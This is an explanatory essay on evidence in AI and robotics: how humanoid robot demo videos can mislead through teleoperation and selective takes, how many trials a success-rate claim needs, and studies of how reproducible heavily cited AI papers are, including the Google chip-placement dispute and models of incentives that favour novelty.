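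The Carnegie Mellon visitors solved the puzzle because, unlike people watching a film, they could stand in the robot's way, ask for something the operators hadn't planned and look at the crowd instead of the machine.

### Humanoid films in 2025 and 2026

Humanoid robots have since become an industry, and people still often suspect a hidden operator. In October 2025 the Wall Street Journal tested NEO, a home robot made by the company 1X. A voice told the reporter that it belonged to a remote operator in another room of the building. Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026), a short film with notes on its sources, recounts the test. It also quotes the technology reviewer Marques Brownlee, who said that 1X had labelled the two scenes in its video where NEO acted alone, answering a door and putting away dishes. The head of 1X, Bernt Børnich, replied that everything the video marked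 as AI was fully autonomous.

Accounts still differ on how much NEO does by itself. 1X's page says the robot works autonomously by default, and that customers can book an expert to guide it through chores it doesn't know. *Media Monitor*'s summary of the MIT Technology Review article, from October 2026, says it still needs a remote operator for most tasks. Both could be true if NEO doesn't know most chores.

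The same summary reports that demonstrations often obscure remote control or scripted movement, and that today's most advanced robots can perform complex tasks they have seen before but will very probably fail at anything outside their training. In 2026, Jonathan Hurst of Agility Robotics, which makes humanoids for warehouses, said useful work in homes was ten years away. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, said in January of that year that none of the companies building humanoids knew how to make them smart enough to be useful. The claim about remote control is easier to check than the views of Hurst and LeCun, who have their own approaches to promote. Predictions like theirs about AI have often been too cautious.

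Rodney Brooks has a different concern, which TechRadar's *Quote of the day by roboticist Rodney Brooks* discussed in August. He says that a robot's appearance makes a promise about what it can do and how clever it is. A person who can do a cartwheel can nearly always open a cupboard, so viewers who see a human-shaped robot do a cartwheel may assume it can open a cupboard. They would probably not assume this after watching a film of a wheeled box doing something equally hard.

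On 28 October 2026, Token Runner checked ten videos by six makers to see if the maker had stated, in the video or on its own page, whether the robot was acting by itself.

| What the maker stated | Videos | Makers |
|---|---|---|
| The robot is autonomous | 3 | Figure (all three) |
| Partly labelled | 1 | AGIBOT |
| Not stated | 5 | Boston Dynamics (three), Unitree, UBTECH |
| Not checked | 1 | 1X (the video had no captions to read) |

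Token Runner picked this small sample itself, and the three videos with a clear statement all come from one company, so the sample is better evidence of six firms' habits than of robot films in general. A robot in an unlabeled video may still have been autonomous, and Token Runner itself notes that a label doesn't prove autonomy. A company's practice can also vary. Unitree marked a September post "Fully Autonomous" but put no such label on its most-watched film of October, whose launch post on X had 14.7 million impressions.

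That film introduced the H2-X, a humanoid that the Chinese robot maker Unitree unveiled on 21 October. Global Times' *Unitree unveils H2-X 'Kung Fu Legend Guardian'* (2026) describes martial-arts moves and scenes in which the robot shields a person from an attack and lifts the front of a car. Xinhua's *Meet "real-life robot superhero"* (2026), published on the evening of 22 October, reported the flying kicks and the four-metre drop without any caveat.

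Earlier that day, at a conference in Hangzhou, an H2-X attempted a side flip in front of an audience. It lost its balance on landing and fell, and part of one leg came off. Global Times' *Unitree's newly unveiled humanoid robot stumbles at demo* (2026) reported that Unitree had not commented three days later. Some Chinese social media users called for stronger legs and more testing, while others thought such glitches were natural. Unitree's shares rose 20 percent the day after the fall.

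One clean landing in the launch film and one fall in front of an audience are compatible with the H2-X landing its flip nine times in ten or one time in ten. The fall therefore doesn't show that the film was misleading. At the higher rate, the film is fair and an occasional fall is unsurprising. At the lower rate, a fall is likely, and Unitree could probably still film a clean landing with enough takes. Nobody outside Unitree knows how many takes the film needed.

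Humanoids also vary more from one session to the next than older robots do. In *Rethink Repeatable Measures of Robot Performance with Statistical Query*, Weng, Capito and colleagues (2025) ran the same positioning test three times on an industrial arm and on a G1, a smaller humanoid from Unitree. The arm's average error was 0.017 millimetres each time, with almost no variation. The G1's average error changed substantially between runs, so one good session would not have predicted the next.

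Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, had talked about this gap at the same conference. 观察者网's *刚发布一天，宇树机器人空翻表演甩断腿* (2026), a Chinese news site's report on the fall, quotes him as describing a mismatch between what an AI model commands and what a real robot does, especially when the robot touches things. Wang nevertheless expected a breakthrough within one to three years. The report also cites the market researcher IDC, which found that 69 percent of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026 went to research and teaching, performances and displays, and government data collection. Some of those buyers need only a robot that performs well in front of an audience.

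### The makers' side

Roboticists have good reasons to stage their early films. A new robot is expensive and falls over, so engineers hang it from a frame. It can't yet cope with clutter, so they clear the table. One repair to the humanoid in *Behind the Curtain* took ten hours or more, and others took up to two weeks. A group that waited until its robot could work unaided in a stranger's kitchen would have nothing to show its funders for years.

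In *Interpreting Robot Tech Demo Videos*, part of his Hacking Academia series on academic life, Michael Milford distinguishes highly staged films from composites of several shots and films of technology already in use, and asks viewers to work out which kind they are watching. He does not treat staging as a fault in itself. He also explains why a newer film can look worse than an older one. A drone that relies on cameras around the room to locate it can fly more impressively than one that has only its own sensors. The drone with only its own sensors may still be the greater advance, but viewers will miss this unless its makers explain that they removed the room cameras.

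Teleoperation also has honest uses. Steering a robot through a chore produces a recording that a model can learn from. Most laboratories collect their training data this way, and it is one reason 1X uses operators for NEO. A teleoperated demonstration is also a fair test of the robot's body. The blog post *Teleoperation is Always the Butt of the Joke* defends the Optimus robots that served drinks at a Tesla event in 2024 on these grounds. Opinion turned against them once people learned that operators had been steering, but the robots had still walked among the guests without falling over, which is hard for a machine on two legs. The post is right about the walking, though the guests had less reason to be impressed by the conversation.

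Pressure to impress affects academics as well as companies. A researcher in human-robot interaction, writing for Red Hat, repeats the field's phrase "demo or die" and says that survival in a robotics career depends on memorable demonstrations. A group that labels all the help its system receives in a demonstration may look worse than a rival that labels none.

In *Tips for Making a Good Robot Video*, Evan Ackerman, who covers robots for IEEE Spectrum, advises roboticists who want to be open about their demonstrations to state any help the robot receives on the video itself, not in the description below it. He also likes to see about 15 seconds of failures at the end. Putting the label in the picture matters because people repost clips without their descriptions. For social media, Ackerman recommends a separate clip of ten seconds or less that shows one striking result. That clip, which will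 probably reach the most people, has no room for the failures.

Figure, the maker of the three labelled videos, also publishes a success rate. In September it reported on a model that it had first trained on videos of people. The robot succeeded in 56 percent of attempts in 30 homes it had never seen, against 9 percent for the same system without that training. Figure counts an attempt as failed if a person has to step in for safety. These are the company's own measurements, but they are much more informative than its films. Viewers could not have told the two systems apart from one finished clip, because Figure could have filmed a success with either. It would have had a 94 percent chance of at least one good take in 30 attempts with the 9 percent system, and a 91 percent chance in three attempts with the 56 percent system.

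### How many trials a claim needs

A count of successes is far better evidence than a film, but a short count leaves a lot of room for luck. Suppose the shirt robot folds ten shirts in ten attempts. A robot with a true success rate of 69 percent would do that with probability 0.69¹⁰, or about 2.5 percent, which is the usual cutoff for the lower end of a 95 percent interval. Ten out of ten is therefore compatible with a robot that fails almost a third of the time.

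Twenty successes in twenty trials raise the lower limit on the success rate to 83 percent, according to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for machines that act in the world. A laundry that wanted a lower limit of 99 percent would need nearly 370 successes in a row.

| Attempts | Lowest true rate compatible with a perfect score | Margin around a score of 50 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 69% | ±31 points |
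| 20 | 83% | ±22 points |
| 50 | 93% | ±14 points |
| 100 | 96% | ±10 points |
| 200 | 98% | ±7 points |

The figures assume that the group decided on the number of attempts in advance and reported all of them. Choosing which attempts to report can make a count misleading, just as choosing which to show can make a film misleading. If a robot succeeds 80 percent of the time and makes 100 attempts, there is a 93 percent chance that it will succeed at least ten times in a row at some point. A group that reported only that streak would make the robot look perfect. The figures also assume that the attempts are independent, and *Physical AI* warns that robot trials may share a setup, an operator or a hot motor.

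Comparing two robots takes more attempts, because luck affects both scores. With the usual thresholds (a 5 percent risk of seeing a difference that isn't there, and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real one), the number of attempts per robot is roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

For success rates of 90 and 80 percent, the terms in the square brackets add up to 0.25 and the squared difference is 0.01, so n is about 200, which matches the number of scenes Gläßer and colleagues calculated. Rates closer to 50 percent require more attempts because chance makes results vary most there. *Physical AI* gives 356 attempts per robot to distinguish 70 percent from 60 percent. Halving the gap between the rates roughly quadruples the number of attempts needed. If the two shirt robots made only 20 attempts each, the 80 percent robot would tie with or beat the 90 percent one about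 a quarter of the time.

Robot-learning papers usually report far fewer attempts than this. Arkhangelskiy surveyed 13 recent papers on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. The papers most often reported 10 to 20 attempts per condition, and none gave confidence intervals or paired tests. Arkhangelskiy was promoting a method that gets more information from each attempt by measuring time taken as well as success or failure, but the low counts don't depend on that method. The simulated benchmark *RoboLab* (2026) also runs only ten attempts per task. It describes its single-task scores as coarse and recommends at least 100 attempts for finer comparisons. By the formula above, even 100 would be too few to distinguish a 90 percent success rate from an 80 percent one on a single task.

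*A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), from the Toyota Research Institute, describes a much better evaluation. The researchers tested whether a robot trained on hundreds of tasks learns a new one better than a robot trained on that task alone. They ran 1,800 real-world trials, with 50 for each combination of task, model and condition. They compared the models blind and in random order, and they aimed for tasks that the robots would complete about half the time, since two models that always succeed can't be told apart. The broad training helped overall, though not in every task. After finishing the evaluations, the researchers discovered an error in how they had prepared the training data, and they reported it.

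By the formula, even fifty attempts are enough only to reliably distinguish a 50 percent success rate from one of about 76 percent, not from one of 60 percent. The Toyota group got more information from its trials by combining tasks. Its researchers also warned that many robotics papers may be "measuring statistical noise". *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot hands, calls this remark the strongest sentence in the literature. The survey recommends about 100 real attempts for reporting a single success rate, and says that a claim about unfamiliar objects depends on how many objects the group tried, not on the number of attempts.

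Robot tests often use few attempts for practical reasons. If each attempt and reset takes three minutes, comparing two shirt robots over 200 attempts each takes 20 hours, and a paper may cover ten tasks. Machines also wear out. *RoboPSer* (2026), which taught a robot hand to spin a pen, cut some tests from 50 attempts to between 10 and 40 to spare the hardware and keep the motors cool, and reported the wider uncertainty intervals that resulted.

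Small samples are enough when the improvement is very large. If the old method folds no shirts in ten attempts and the new one folds all ten, luck is not a plausible explanation. The first robot to do something often has that kind of lead, which is the best statistical case for letting striking results go first. But 20 attempts are too few to support a claim of beating last year's best score by five points. *Physical AI* cites an audit of one simulated benchmark, LIBERO, which found that many reported improvements were not statistically significant.

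A success rate also leaves out how a robot fails. A robot that folds a shirt but drops it at the last moment scores the same as one that never moves, though an engineer would much rather start with the first. In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) asked researchers to describe the test conditions and the kinds of failure, and to use several measures besides success rate.

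Film can make a demonstration easier to check if the group keeps every attempt. For *RoboPSer*, an independent rater rescored 250 filmed trials and agreed with every original verdict. Arkhangelskiy published synchronised video and sensor records for each attempt, so sceptics can look for human help or lenient scoring. Some groups go further and let outsiders run tests on shared robots or in competitions.

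### What one success establishes

In 1978 McCarthy wrote that nobody had built a robot with two arms that could handle objects and also move around on legs or wheels. One genuine film of such a robot would have proved him wrong, even if the robot had failed a hundred times before, because a single counterexample disproves a claim that nobody has done something.

What viewers can conclude from the film depends on what its makers disclose. If a person was steering the robot, the film shows that the arms, motors and balance are good enough for the task and that a person can control them well enough to do it. If the robot was acting alone, the film shows that the software can manage the task too, at least with the shirt and table in the film. If the editor joined several takes, it shows only that each part of the task worked at least once.

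Whether one success is enough depends on what people want to do with it. It may be enough for a researcher deciding whether to work on cloth, since the film shows that the problem isn't hopeless. A laundry can tolerate some failures, because a dropped shirt can be picked up, but it needs to know roughly how many to expect. A few minutes of smooth driving are almost no evidence that a self-driving car is safe, because a car that crashed once a week would look just as good for most of that week.

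*Behind the Curtain* describes one such success. A humanoid robot had failed for months to take the cap off a bottle. Late one night its arm moved slowly to the bottle, gripped it and, jittering a good deal, got the cap off. That single success became one second of the engineers' demonstration video.

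## Whether heavily cited AI results can be reproduced

By the time the shirt paper has 400 citations, many researchers will have quoted its figure of 18 successes in 20, and perhaps none will have tried to reproduce it. A Norwegian team has measured how often the results of well-known AI papers can be reproduced. It chose papers about software, so the tests required no robots.

### Thirty heavily cited papers

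Gundersen and colleagues selected the ten most cited AI papers that reported experiments from each of 2012, 2014 and 2016, using citation counts as of January 2018. By the time the study appeared in the 2025 AAAI conference proceedings, the median paper had 1,666 citations and the most cited had more than 34,000.

The team set aside eight of the 30 papers because reproducing them would have required new data or special hardware. For the other 22, it found the authors' code and data for seven papers and only the data for 15. It then spent up to 40 hours of focused work on each paper. The researchers didn't ask the authors for help because they thought a paper should contain everything a reader needs.

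The team defined an experiment as one method run on one dataset, so some papers contained dozens. A paper counted as a success if every experiment the team completed led to the same conclusion as the original, a partial success if only some did, and a failure if none did. If the team couldn't complete any experiment, it recorded no result for that paper.

| Shared material | Success | Partial success | Failure | No result | Reproduced at least in part |
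|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code and data (7 papers) | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 86% |
| Data only (15 papers) | 1 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 33% |
| All attempted (22 papers) | 6 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 50% |

An earlier preprint gives the same totals in its text, but its main table lists only ten reproduced papers. The table marks one paper as a failure even though every experiment the team completed agreed with the original. The AAAI version corrects this, and its table lists 11 reproduced papers.

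### What the 50 percent covers

The headline figure of 50 percent excludes the eight papers that the team never started. With them included, outsiders reproduced 11 of 30, or 37 percent. The lower figure better measures how much of the famous literature a competent outsider can check, because private data can prevent reproduction just as a wrong result can.

The overall reproduction rate is a poor estimate of how many papers are wrong. For five of the 22 papers, the team ran out of time or couldn't work out from the text what to do, so it did not test whether the original results were correct. Of the 17 papers for which it completed at least one experiment, 11 (65 percent) held up at least partly.

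| Papers reproduced at least in part | Share | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| 11 of 30 selected | 37% | 20–56% |
| 11 of 22 attempted | 50% | 28–72% |
| 11 of 17 with any result | 65% | 38–86% |
| 6 of 7 with code and data | 86% | 42–100% |
| 5 of 15 with data only | 33% | 12–62% |

The gap between 6 of 7 and 5 of 15 narrowly misses the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance. If sharing code made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 6 percent of the time.

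Papers counted as full or partial successes also varied widely in how many experiments agreed with the original. A paper on judging image quality counted as a full success although the team completed only one of its ten experiments, which agreed. A paper on an optimisation method modelled on honeybees contained 68 experiments, of which the team completed eight, and it counted as a partial success because one agreed. In another partial success, 34 of 46 experiments agreed. Going by the percentages in the published table, the team completed about 119 of the 345 experiments in the 22 papers, and about 61 of those completed agreed with the original. The team fully reproduced only one paper, which contained a single experiment.

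Gundersen and colleagues suspect that their estimate is too high in some ways and too low in others. Heavily cited papers may be better than average, since many people found them worth using. But the papers came out before the leading conferences introduced reproducibility checklists, and authors have probably shared more code since then. The researchers also acknowledge that they could have made mistakes.

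### One person and 255 papers

Edward Raff, who later criticised code rules with Farris, had already tried to reproduce published methods by himself. Over eight years he built JSAT, a library of machine learning methods, by writing each method from its published description. He then reviewed his notes on every paper he had attempted up to 2017, excluding papers whose released code he had looked at and those by people he knew. He had reproduced 162 of the remaining 255, or 63.5 percent, according to his article in The Gradient, *Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning*.

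Raff worked without the authors' code and still did better than the Norwegian team, probably in large part because he had more time. In 2021 he reported that 90 of his successful reproductions had taken a median of 53.5 days and a mean of 218.8, although he hadn't worked on them continuously. The Norwegian team reached its 40-hour limit on 12 of its 22 papers before finishing all the experiments.

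Raff also had the advantage of choosing papers for a library he was building, mostly on statistical methods, so each one made the next a little easier. The Norwegian papers ranged across AI. Raff failed to reproduce every paper he tried on fairness or on Bayesian methods, which update probabilities as evidence arrives, and he attributes this to his own background rather than to those fields. He counted a paper as reproduced if at least 75 percent of its claims held up, which is stricter than the Norwegian study's definition of partial success but looser than its definition of success.

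Raff also emailed authors for help with 50 papers. He reproduced 22 of the 26 papers whose authors replied, or 85 percent, and one of the other 24. Gundersen and colleagues describe this as a rise in his overall rate from 63.5 to 84 percent, but the higher figure applies only to those 26 papers. Careful authors may be more likely both to answer emails and to write reproducible papers, so the replies may not explain the whole gap. Still, an experienced reader who can't reproduce a paper alone probably won't succeed without its authors' help.

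In Raff (2021), in *Research Reproducibility as a Survival Analysis*, the same author argues that researchers shouldn't sort papers into reproducible and irreproducible at all. He borrows a method that medical researchers use to study how long patients live, and treats a failed attempt as a paper that nobody has reproduced yet. The model estimates the rate at which papers become reproduced at time t:

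λ(t | x) = λ₀(t) × exp(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …)

Here λ₀(t) is a baseline rate of reproduction, each x is a feature of the paper, such as readability, and each β measures how much that feature speeds up or slows down reproduction. Papers that Raff rated excellent for readability had about 4.5 times the baseline rate, and papers he rated low had about a quarter of it. He had no record of how long he spent on failed attempts, so he assumed 218.8 days for each, but the broad pattern was the same when he assumed 53.5 days. Because he both rated and reproduced the papers, an easy reproduction may have made a paper seem clearer to him.

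### AI agents as reproducers

Software agents could do the extra hours of work. In 2025 OpenAI released PaperBench, which tests how well AI systems can reproduce recent machine learning papers by writing the code themselves. OpenAI also had eight doctoral students from leading universities attempt the task. After 48 hours they had scored 41.4 percent, higher than every AI system tested at the time, according to The Decoder's *AI struggles to match human researchers in paper replication test*. The score measures how much of the work a participant completed, not the share of papers that can be reproduced.

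*Comparing Human-Only, AI-Assisted, and AI-Led Teams on Assessing Research Reproducibility* (Brodeur et al., 2025) reports another experiment, in which 288 researchers, randomly assigned to 103 teams, tried to reproduce results from published social science papers. Some teams worked without AI, some used it as an assistant, and some had an AI do the checking with minimal guidance. The teams without AI reproduced results as often as those with an AI assistant, and both did much better than the AI-led teams.

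These scores are out of date because both tests used models far weaker than today's. If an agent obtains the published result from the text alone, that is good evidence that the text is complete, unless the agent saw the code during training. Failure is weaker evidence that the text is incomplete, because the agent, like a human reproducer, may be a weak programmer.

### Social science as a yardstick

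Whether 50 or 63.5 percent is a bad rate depends partly on the rates in other fields. The largest recent comparison comes from SCORE, a programme funded by the US defence research agency DARPA, in which 865 researchers examined social and behavioural science papers from 2009 to 2018. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues report that 49 percent of 164 papers replicated, meaning that a new study found a statistically significant effect in the same direction. The effects were also much smaller in the new studies, with a median correlation of 0.10 compared with 0.25 in the originals. The researchers judged success in thirteen ways, which gave rates from 29 to 75 percent.

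SCORE's 49 percent is close to the Norwegian 50 percent, but the two figures measure different things. SCORE's replicators collected new data or used data that the original authors hadn't analysed, while the Norwegian team used the original datasets. A comparable test of an AI paper about labelling photographs would need new photographs, and a program that matches its old score could still do worse on those. SCORE also sampled papers from 62 journals without picking the most cited, and other researchers reviewed its replicators' plans in advance.

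A closer comparison is SCORE's test of whether the same analysis of the same data gives the same result. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) reports that 54 percent of 143 papers reproduced precisely and 74 percent at least approximately. By that measure, social science did as well as AI or better, although rerunning a statistical analysis usually takes much less work than rebuilding a learning system. Raff thought that machine learning was doing better than most disciplines, but his comparison overstates machine learning's advantage if the other disciplines' rates come from studies that had to collect new data.

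SCORE has the same denominator problem. Its researchers checked 600 papers for data sharing and found the original data available for only 24 percent, so nobody could run this test on most of the literature.

### How much shared code helps

SCORE also found that 91 percent of papers reproduced at least approximately when their authors had shared both data and code, compared with 38 percent when the checkers had to reconstruct the dataset from public sources. As with the Norwegian 86 and 33 percent, it is unclear how much of the difference comes from sharing itself, because researchers who share may also be more careful.

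Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2025), in *The reliability of replications*, addressed that problem by randomly assigning 85 teams to two groups, both of which tried to reproduce the same study of immigration and policy preferences. One group received the original paper and its code, and the other received only a description of the method and results. In the first group, 95.7 percent of the reproduced results matched the original in direction and statistical significance, compared with 89.3 percent in the second. The code helped, but by much less than the Norwegian comparison suggests. This finding may not generalize well to neural networks, though, because it comes from one social science study that most teams could reproduce without code.

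Raff found that papers with public code were hardly more reproducible than others when he tried to reproduce them without using that code. This fits the idea that code helps because people run it, and that papers with code aren't much better written than others.

Shared code does not always run, either. Gundersen and colleagues mention that other researchers tried to reproduce eight language-processing papers from open code and data and succeeded with a quarter of them. That is far below 86 percent, but both samples are tiny.

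In the Norwegian study, missing information about data hurt reproducibility much more than messy code, which did little harm. The team reproduced none of the five papers whose named dataset didn't match the version online, and none of the four that didn't explain how the data was divided between training and testing. It also failed to reproduce the two papers that provided code only in compiled form, which a computer can run but people can't easily inspect. The researchers ranked the problems using a statistical model that fitted 20 kinds of problem to 22 papers, with nothing held back to test it, so the simple counts are more trustworthy than the ranking.

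### Google's chip-placement paper

A dispute over a celebrated Google paper also centres on inaccessible data and compiled code. A computer chip contains large components called macros, mostly memory, and many more small ones. Where the macros go affects the length of the wiring, the chip's speed and its power use. In June 2021, researchers at Google reported in *Nature* that a program could arrange the macros in under six hours and match or beat human engineers on every key measure. They trained the program on 20 blocks from Google's own AI chips, called Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), and reported results for five others.

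The program learns by reinforcement, which means trying actions and receiving a score. It divides the chip into a grid and places the macros one at a time. A simpler method then arranges clusters of the small components, and the program receives a score for the whole layout. Lower costs are better:

cost = wirelength + 0.5 × density + 0.5 × congestion

This cost is a quick stand-in for the real measures, which engineers only get after other software has worked out all the wiring.

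Igor Markov, a chip-design researcher, lists his objections in *Reevaluating Google’s Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement*. Google didn't share the TPU blocks, and the code it released seven months after its paper was missing key parts. The reported six hours didn't include training on 20 blocks. Google's paper also didn't describe the human designers' qualifications or how hard they had tried. Other Google researchers found in a study that older methods worked better, but the company refused to let them publish it. In 2022 Google dismissed a researcher who had raised concerns, and he alleged fraud in a lawsuit. The lead authors of Google's paper reject the allegation.

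A group at the University of California, San Diego, led by Chung-Kuan Cheng and Andrew Kahng, rebuilt the missing parts and tested the method on public chip designs. In 2023 it reported that human experts and simulated annealing usually did better. Simulated annealing is a decades-old method that repeatedly moves and swaps blocks, sometimes accepting a worse layout to avoid getting stuck. The lead authors, Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini, replied that the group had skipped the practice stage, and told The Register (2023) that a learning method will naturally perform worse if it can't learn from experience. In *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024), they and Jeff Dean of Google added that the group had used too little computing power, stopped training too early and tested on outdated chip technology.

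Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, have since revised their work to meet these objections. They used the pre-trained model that Google released in August 2024, collected training experience with 256 parallel jobs, up from 26, trained for twice the recommended time and added designs in a more modern technology. Their runs scored better than Google's published reference result on its one public test design, which suggests that they were running the program properly.

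They tested three designs in three manufacturing technologies, for nine cases. A commercial tool produced the shortest wiring in eight of them. Simulated annealing beat Google's pre-trained program on wiring in seven, though Google's program did better than annealing on one measure of timing in more than half. For one processor design, Google's method used about 21,500 processor-hours, annealing about 900 and the commercial tool fewer than three. They also found that the score the program learns to reduce poorly predicts the quality of the finished chip. Across 30 good layouts of one design, its rank correlation was 0.40 with wiring length and below 0.1 with the two timing measures, where 1 means the same ranking and 0 means no relation. The program could also train successfully in one run and fail in the next, on the same machine with the same settings.

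Google's main answer is that its engineers have used the method, now called AlphaChip, in three further generations of TPU, for a growing share of the blocks and with a widening lead over human experts. Few companies would keep using a tool on their most important chips if it did harm. But the comparison with human experts is Google's own, and use alone doesn't show that the method beats the commercial software or annealing. A critic told Communications of the ACM that Google could settle the matter by running the public benchmarks itself.

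The San Diego group's study was a replication, as defined at the start, because it tested the method on other chips. Nobody outside Google can attempt a reproduction without the TPU blocks. Both sides could be right about their own tests if a program trained on TPU blocks works well on those blocks but is mediocre on other chips. Even then, little of the paper's broader claim would hold, and the evidence on public designs favours the critics.

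Both sides also have a stake in the outcome. Markov works for Synopsys, which sells chip-design software, and the San Diego university developed one of the programs that Google claimed to have beaten. In 2023 Kahng retracted the article he had written to introduce the paper to *Nature*'s readers. That September the journal warned readers that it was investigating the paper's claims. A year later it removed the warning and published an addendum to the paper. Google says the investigation found entirely in its favour, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Google DeepMind publishes paper refuting criticism of AI chip design platform AlphaChip*. The ACM, which published Markov's critique, has attached a notice to it while investigating its content and disclosures.

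The *Nature* paper has not been retracted. Cheng and colleagues report that, as of November 2025, Google had still not released all the data and code behind it.

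## Whether the pressure for novelty crowds out reproducible work

Few groups spend years testing somebody else's paper, as the San Diego researchers did with Google's chip-placement method. One explanation is that the pressure for novelty crowds such work out. Researchers have limited time, reviewers ask what is new, and committees give little credit for repeating other people's results. If that is right, a field can neglect reproducible work even though nearly all its members approve of it.

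### Why the hours go to new work

Suppose a doctoral student in the shirt group has three free months. The student could develop a new way to grip sleeves, or try to reproduce a rival's folding robot and might end up with a paper that reviewers find unoriginal. Reproducing a paper typically took Raff nearly two months, and his work didn't require a robot. The same choice comes up within a single paper. Comparing the group's robot with the rival's over 200 attempts each would take about 20 hours, which the student could instead spend on a feature that reviewers will notice.

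*Expanding search in the space of empirical ML* (2018) notes that nearly every call for papers in machine learning uses the word "novel", but organisers rarely define it. It argues that people usually take the word to mean a new algorithm or model, which discourages researchers from studying how known algorithms behave on data from several populations. NeurIPS guidelines have since moved away from that reading, but reviewers have less time for each paper. *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act* (2026) estimates that the field's output doubles every two to three years, and describes reviewers who face dozens of submissions per cycle. A hurried reviewer can probably recognise a new method more easily than a careful test of an old one.

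Amsterdam Data Science's *Estimating Reproducibility of AI Research* says that reproducing someone else's work takes time and resources but brings no scientific credit and doesn't help with promotion. In *Repeat, Reproduce, Replicate*, a column for Communications of the ACM, Kode Vicious complains that universities grade researchers less on how well their ideas work than on how many papers they get into prestigious venues. The column suggests that first-year graduate students reproduce recent award-winning papers and publish any errors they find as their first papers.

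Counts of published replications are scarce for AI, but other sciences have some. *Are Psychology Journals Anti-replication?* cites a study of the 100 journals with the highest impact factors, in which 1 percent of published studies were replications, and a survey in which 54 percent of social science reviewers preferred studies with new findings. The share of replications depends on the definition, though. In three 1993 issues of one leading psychology journal, 33 of 42 papers were replications if one includes those that tested an old idea in a new way. *Estimating the replicability of highly cited clinical research (2004–2018)* identified 89 heavily cited medical studies and found a suitable replication for only 24.

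Pressure for new results can also make a group's own work less reliable without dishonesty. Suppose the shirt robot succeeds 80 percent of the time and the student tries ten changes, none of which helps. With 20 attempts per change, there is about a 50 percent chance that at least one change will succeed 19 or 20 times. If that happens, the student will believe that this change raised the success rate to 95 percent or more. A second round of 200 attempts would probably correct the mistake, but the student would then have nothing new to publish.

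### A model in which careless laboratories spread

Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The Natural Selection of Bad Science*, worked out what might happen to a whole field under these conditions. They simulated 100 laboratories that test hypotheses, only one in ten of which is true. Each laboratory has a level of power, W, which is its chance of recognising a true hypothesis. It also has a level of effort, e, from 1 to 100, which represents how rigorous its methods are. The chance that it mistakes a false hypothesis for a true one is

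α = W / (1 + (1 − W)e)

More effort therefore means fewer false alarms, but it also takes longer. In each round, a laboratory starts a new study with probability

h = 1 − 0.2 × log₁₀(e)

Journals in the model publish every positive result on a new question and no negative ones. With W fixed at 0.8, the formulas give these figures for 100 rounds.

| Effort | False alarm rate | Studies started | Papers published | Share of papers that are wrong |
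|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 5% | 62 | 8 | 36% |
| 15 | 20% | 76 | 20 | 69% |
| 1 | 67% | 100 | 68 | 88% |

In the model, a laboratory with an effort of 15 publishes about two and a half times as many papers as one with an effort of 75. It starts somewhat more studies, but most of its advantage comes from false positives, which journals can't distinguish from real discoveries.

After every round, one of the older laboratories closes. The program then picks ten laboratories at random, and the one with the most accumulated credit founds a successor that copies its methods with small random changes. This represents successful professors whose students start their own groups. Over many generations, effort falls to nearly the minimum and most published results are false, although nobody in the model cheats or even decides to be less careful. Smaldino and McElreath compare the process to the evolution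 of giraffes, whose necks grew longer because long-necked animals left more offspring, not because any animal stretched its neck.

Smaldino and McElreath expected that replication might prevent this decline in effort, so they made conditions very favourable to it. Journals accepted every replication, and each one earned half the credit of a new result. A laboratory whose result failed to replicate lost 100 times the credit that the paper had earned. When laboratories were free to choose, the share of replications rose from 1 percent to about 8 percent, but effort still collapsed. Requiring half of each laboratory's studies to be replications only slowed the decline.

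A simpler version of the simulation, without copying, suggests why. With enough replication, careful laboratories did better on average than careless ones. But a few careless laboratories were lucky enough not to be caught, and they had the highest scores. Since laboratories copy the most successful ones, these few laboratories matter more than the average.

Smaldino and McElreath acknowledge that publication volume rarely decides a career alone, and that plenty of good science survives. Their real-world evidence also comes from outside AI. In 44 reviews of social and behavioural science papers published from 1960 to 2011, studies had an average 24 percent chance of detecting a small effect. That chance didn't improve over the period, although a well-known 1962 paper had urged researchers to raise it.

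The result also depends on what effort can buy. Stewart and Plotkin (2020), in *The natural selection of good science*, changed the model so that a laboratory could work harder at choosing its hypotheses, by reading widely or developing theory. The chance that a hypothesis is true then becomes

P(true) = (b₀ + b₁(e − 1)) / e

where b₀ is the chance with minimum effort and b₁ is the most that effort can achieve. They set b₀ at 1 percent and b₁ at 25 percent. High effort now became stable, and false alarms stayed near the lowest rate that the available methods allowed. A laboratory that cut corners would test worse ideas, its own tests would reject more of them, and it would publish less. When Stewart and Plotkin instead gave everybody good hypotheses for free, effort collapsed again. Careful work in their model survives because it is the way to get good ideas, not because good ideas are common.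 The careless outcome remains possible too, and a field that starts close to it will slide into it.

It isn't clear which version fits AI better. Stewart and Plotkin's seems to fit where researchers can use theory to predict which ideas are likely to work. But much of deep learning lacks such theory, and trying another change can take less effort than working out whether it should work, which is closer to Smaldino and McElreath's version.

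Both models also assume that laboratories pick published results to replicate more or less at random, whereas AI researchers mostly rerun the methods they want to beat, a practice Donoho considers essential to the field. *Low replicability can support robust and efficient science* defends such selective replication with a simulation based on citation patterns in psychology. Nearly 40 percent of psychology articles receive five citations or fewer within three years, so replicating them would help hardly anyone. In the simulation, researchers concentrate their replications on findings in roughly the top tenth by citations. This is a good argument for letting most papers go unchecked, as long as researchers check the popular ones. The clinical studies suggest they often don't, and the Norwegian team could reproduce only half of the heavily cited AI papers it attempted.

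### What AI papers emphasise and document

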